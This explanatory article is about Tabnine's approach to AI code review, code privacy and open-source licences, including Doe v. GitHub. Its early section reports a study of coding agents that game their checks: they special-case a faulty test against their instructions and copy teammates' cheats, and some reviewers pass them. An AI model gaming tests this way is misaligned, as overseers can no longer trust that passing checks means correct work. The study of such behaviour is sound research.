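Because human review is a bottleneck, companies are likely to leave much of the checking to other AIs. DevClass asked Peter Guagenti, then Tabnine's president, whether AI-written tests could validate AI-written code. He admitted the risk, but said that human programmers also write tests they want their own code to pass. He proposed using different models, prompts and context for writing code and for validating it, so that the agents check each other's work.

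How well this works depends on whether the author and reviewer make the same mistakes. Suppose the author gets 10% of changes wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of those. Then 1% of all changes are wrong and get through. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and misses 80% of the mistakes, that rises to 8%.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some evidence on this. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted in a shared record also cheated.

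In one experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the workers judged each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. So a model can copy a cheat and still recognise one when reviewing code, which is encouraging for AI review. But these cheats were blatant, such as returning the wrong answer that a faulty test expected. A missing page or table is harder to catch, because the author and the reviewer may make the same false assumption.

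Rejecting the cheats also didn't stop them from spreading. Of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, 59 also cheated. This is a problem for Yahav's remedies, because the context engine and the learned part of coaching both draw on a company's past code. If a cheat gets into that code, the engine may offer it to other agents as standard practice. An explicit correction would help only partly. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

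After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it had already been labelled there as accepted.

The rates vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating may be much rarer in ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

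In the Software Engineering Radio interview, the Stack Overflow episode, the Pulse 2.0 interview and his post on the keynote, Yahav mostly attributes an AI's failures to what it doesn't know about the company. He doesn't discuss agents that game their checks. He comes closest when he warns about trivial tests. His explanation doesn't fit Vaid's agents, which broke a rule in their instructions, or Bowman's grammar program, which had special cases for names from the tests.

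Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Yahav wants the AI to know as much as the company's best engineer, and Tabnine's context engine draws on a project's existing tests. A company that follows both would have to keep some of its tests out of the context engine.

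## What does he say about code privacy and licences?

The context engine reads a company's own code, and the models it supplies with context were trained on other people's code. A company using such a tool therefore risks leaking its own code and using someone else's without permission. Yahav uses "privacy" for safeguards against leaks and "protection" for safeguards against infringing other people's rights. Code that works may still have been copied in breach of a licence, and on Software Engineering Radio he called protection one facet of trust, separate from whether the code works.

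### From the laptop to the server

In December 2021, in The Changelog's *AI-assisted development is here to stay*, Yahav said that Tabnine never sent developers' code off their machines unless they chose to share it. The model ran locally, and so did the feedback loop that learned from the suggestions they accepted. He thought Tabnine had won people's trust early because they could easily check this, for instance by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the completions kept coming.

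Teams that wanted a model trained on their own code were already an exception, because they had to share that code with Tabnine. Yahav said huge numbers of teams did so, and that Tabnine kept none of the code after training the model. Customers cannot easily check that claim.

In April 2025 Yahav told Software Engineering Radio that inference, or running the model, had mostly moved to servers because it needs specialised chips. The laptop still analysed and indexed the current project, while a server indexed the whole organisation's code, tickets and documents. A model can use only what is in its prompt, so the relevant code has to be sent to wherever the model runs, and giving the model better context means revealing more in the prompt.

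This makes it important who controls the server. Yahav listed four options in the Pulse 2.0 interview:

| Deployment | Where Tabnine's server software runs | Who outside the company could see the code |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | On servers that Tabnine manages for many customers | Tabnine and its suppliers |
| Private cloud | In a part of a cloud provider's data centre reserved for the customer | The cloud provider, in principle |
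| On premises | On the company's own machines | Nobody, unless the software sends data out |
| Air-gapped | On the company's own machines, with no link to the internet | Nobody, unless someone carries the data out |

Tabnine had private-cloud and air-gapped versions by 2023. That year, Yahav told the Data Engineering Podcast that several customers ran it on their own isolated hardware. He named privacy and security as one of the two biggest barriers to adopting machine learning, because customers don't want to send their information outside the organisation.

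### Does the code never leave?

In the Pulse 2.0 interview, Yahav said customers need to trust "that your code never leaves your environment", and he promised "No outbound connections, no telemetry, no silent updates". Yet Tabnine also offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies usually run their models on their own servers or through a large cloud provider, so when an engineer asks Claude to fix a function, the code normally has to leave the customer's machines.

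Whether the promise holds then depends on what counts as the company's environment. The code may never leave it if it includes the company's account with a cloud provider that hosts Claude, but does leave if it means the company's own building. Yahav doesn't say in the interview which he means, or how the promise applies to outside models. He had told Software Engineering Radio that the choice of model depended partly on a customer's "deployment restrictions" and preferred cloud provider, so he knew that not every model suits every deployment.

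Strict privacy could therefore mean a weaker model. In April 2025 Claude Sonnet ranked first in Tabnine's internal benchmarks, and Yahav called it a safe choice. A company with no outside connection would probably have had to use something else, such as a model that anyone can download. He said some of these, including Meta's Llama 3.3, also performed very well, but he didn't say how far behind Claude Sonnet they were.

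### Permissive and copyleft licences

Anyone can read open-source code, but most of it comes with conditions. Permissive licences, such as MIT, Apache and BSD, let people use the code in almost any product, including closed products they sell. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), have stricter conditions. Anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code generally has to offer the whole program's source code under the GPL too. A company that finds GPL code in a closed product may have to remove it or publish code it wanted to keep secret.

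Permissive licences also have conditions. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, described attribution as one of the most common conditions in open-source licences. Anyone who copies or builds on the code has to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. The MIT, Apache and BSD licences all have some version of this rule.

### A model trained only on permissive code

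The Changelog's hosts asked Yahav how Tabnine's training data differed from GitHub Copilot's. He thought one difference was that Tabnine had trained only on permissively licensed code. He didn't criticise Copilot directly, and called it a very nice product. The programmers who later sued over Copilot alleged that it had learned from "all available public GitHub repositories".

His reasons were partly legal and partly ethical. When the company started, it didn't know the legal consequences of training on GPL code, so it left that code out. The hosts objected that this meant doing without all the knowledge in the Linux kernel, the GPL-licensed core of the Linux operating system. Yahav said he would like to use it but had enough permissively licensed code without it. He added that he might change his mind if he became convinced that training on GPL code didn't wrong its authors.

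He thought much depended on how much code the tool copied. He doubted that a ten-word prediction could meaningfully be traced to the Linux kernel, but thought that copying ten lines verbatim from it would clearly violate its licence. He stressed that he wasn't a lawyer but expected no lawsuits; one against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI began the following year.

Tabnine has continued to offer a model of this kind. In *Provenance and Attribution*, an undated documentation page, the company says customers can accept every suggestion from its Protected 2 model "without the risk of IP infringement". This claim is too strong, because a model trained on MIT code can reproduce some of it without the notice that the MIT licence requires. Somebody may also have pasted GPL code into a project labelled MIT, and a filter that relies on labels would let that code into the training data.

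Customers could also introduce risks through the code they used to customise a model. In 2021 one host asked whether he could train a Tabnine model on leaked Windows source code. Yahav said he could, and that Tabnine had no way of knowing what customers trained on and didn't want to know.

### Did his position change?

By April 2025 Tabnine was offering models trained on almost everything. Yahav explained that outside models were becoming more powerful, and he wanted customers to be able to use them without worrying about protection. To provide that protection, Tabnine checks the models' output, a feature it announced on 17 December 2024. In the press release, carried in The Manila Times as *Feature enables engineering teams to reduce risk of IP infringement* (2024), the company acknowledged that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others had been trained on public material, much of it not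 freely licensed. According to Tabnine's *Protection*, the company now offers protection with any model, whatever its training data.

His view of copied output hardly changed, and he was still using the Linux kernel as his example in 2025, but his position on training did change. In 2021 he said he would need to be convinced that training on GPL code was ethical. In 2025 he justified offering outside models by saying they were good. He also talked in 2021 about respecting the people who wrote the code, but by 2025 he was talking about protecting the customer. Checking the output does little for a kernel developer who objects to AI companies training on their work. Still, Tabnine didn't train the outside models, and it kept its own for customers who wanted to avoid the problem.

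### How the check works

In Yahav's example, the AI writes some code that turns out to be very similar to part of the Linux kernel. The documentation for the main product and for Tabnine's command-line tool describes roughly this procedure:

1. The software splits the generated code into small windows and computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the input is the same.
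2. It looks up each hash in a Bloom filter. This is a compact table that never misses a hash in the database but occasionally reports one that isn't there.
3. It sends the hashes that seem to match to an attribution service, which finds the source project and its licence.
4. If the licence is permissive, the developer sees the code with a notice of where it came from. If it is the GPL and the company has switched on blocking, the developer doesn't see the code. An agent receives an instruction to rewrite the matching part, and the check runs again.

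The third step normally needs an outbound connection, which matters for the privacy promise. Tabnine says this connection sends only the hashes that the Bloom filter has picked out, never the code itself. The service should therefore receive very little information about code that exists nowhere else. An air-gapped customer can install the whole database instead. Tabnine says the feature needs up to 10 terabytes of storage.

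### What the check misses

Yahav described the check as comparing output with "all of the code out there", but the documentation describes a narrower check. A match has to be at least 150 characters long and cover more than one line. The database contains GitHub projects above a certain level of popularity, and Tabnine updates it about once a quarter. The check would probably miss code copied from an obscure project or from one published last week.

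The check also covers only 19 programming languages, while Yahav said Tabnine supported 80. It doesn't cover PowerShell, whose users' enthusiasm for Tabnine had surprised him in 2023. Tabnine leaves the check off by default in its agent for efficiency, so an administrator has to switch it on.

Rewritten code is harder to catch. Changing a single character normally changes a hash, so a check on the raw text would miss a copy with renamed variables. Yahav said the comparison works "in some abstraction", which may mean that it ignores such details, but a more thorough rewrite could still escape detection. The agent has to rewrite copied code until it passes the check, and the result may be a disguised copy that could still infringe.

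For permissively licensed code, the command-line tool shows the source on screen but doesn't write it into the program's files, because Tabnine doesn't want to clutter them with comments. If the licence requires a notice, the developer has to add it, and one who forgets may break the licence even though the check worked.

How often this matters is uncertain. GitHub says in *Code referencing* that matches to public code typically occur in less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions. If that rate applies to the suggestions developers accept, a company with 100 developers who each accept 20 a day would get fewer than 20 matches a day. Many would be harmless, since the figure counts all public code, including permissively licensed code and standard passages that many people write the same way.

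GitHub's figure comes from a vendor and doesn't measure how often models reproduce code under a restrictive licence. It also leaves out code copied from private projects or from code hosted elsewhere. The figure is of limited use for judging agents, because an agent that writes whole files has more chances to copy something in each answer than a tool that completes a line.

### *Doe v. GitHub*

The lawsuit Yahav didn't expect is only partly resolved. The plaintiffs are programmers who published code on GitHub under various licences. In their complaint, they give examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim", and allege that it leaves out the names, notices and licence terms that came with the code.

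The programmers' main legal argument relies on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a licence notice, without permission. On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim. The court accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to bring the case, but held that Copilot creates a new work that never had a notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy.

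For example, someone who deletes the author's name from an MIT-licensed file and passes it on has removed the information. On the court's reading, a model that generates similar code from patterns it learned has not removed it, even if the result also lacks the author's name. The court declined to consider the plaintiffs' "input" theory of liability because they had forfeited it.

The ruling doesn't settle two claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal. The court also didn't decide whether AI companies may train on GPL code or whether a near-verbatim copy infringes, because the case doesn't include a claim of ordinary copyright infringement. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomes the decision but concedes that it is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, and that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. CCIA is a technology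 trade group that filed a brief supporting the defendants, so it had an incentive to read the ruling broadly.

Tabnine's customers are also in a different position from GitHub, because the court considered the companies behind the tool, not a business that ships a product containing somebody else's GPL code. The check is still useful to such a business, but it also creates evidence, because Tabnine's logs record the matching code, its licence, the user and how many times someone applied the code. A company that ignored the warnings would find it hard to argue later that it didn't know.
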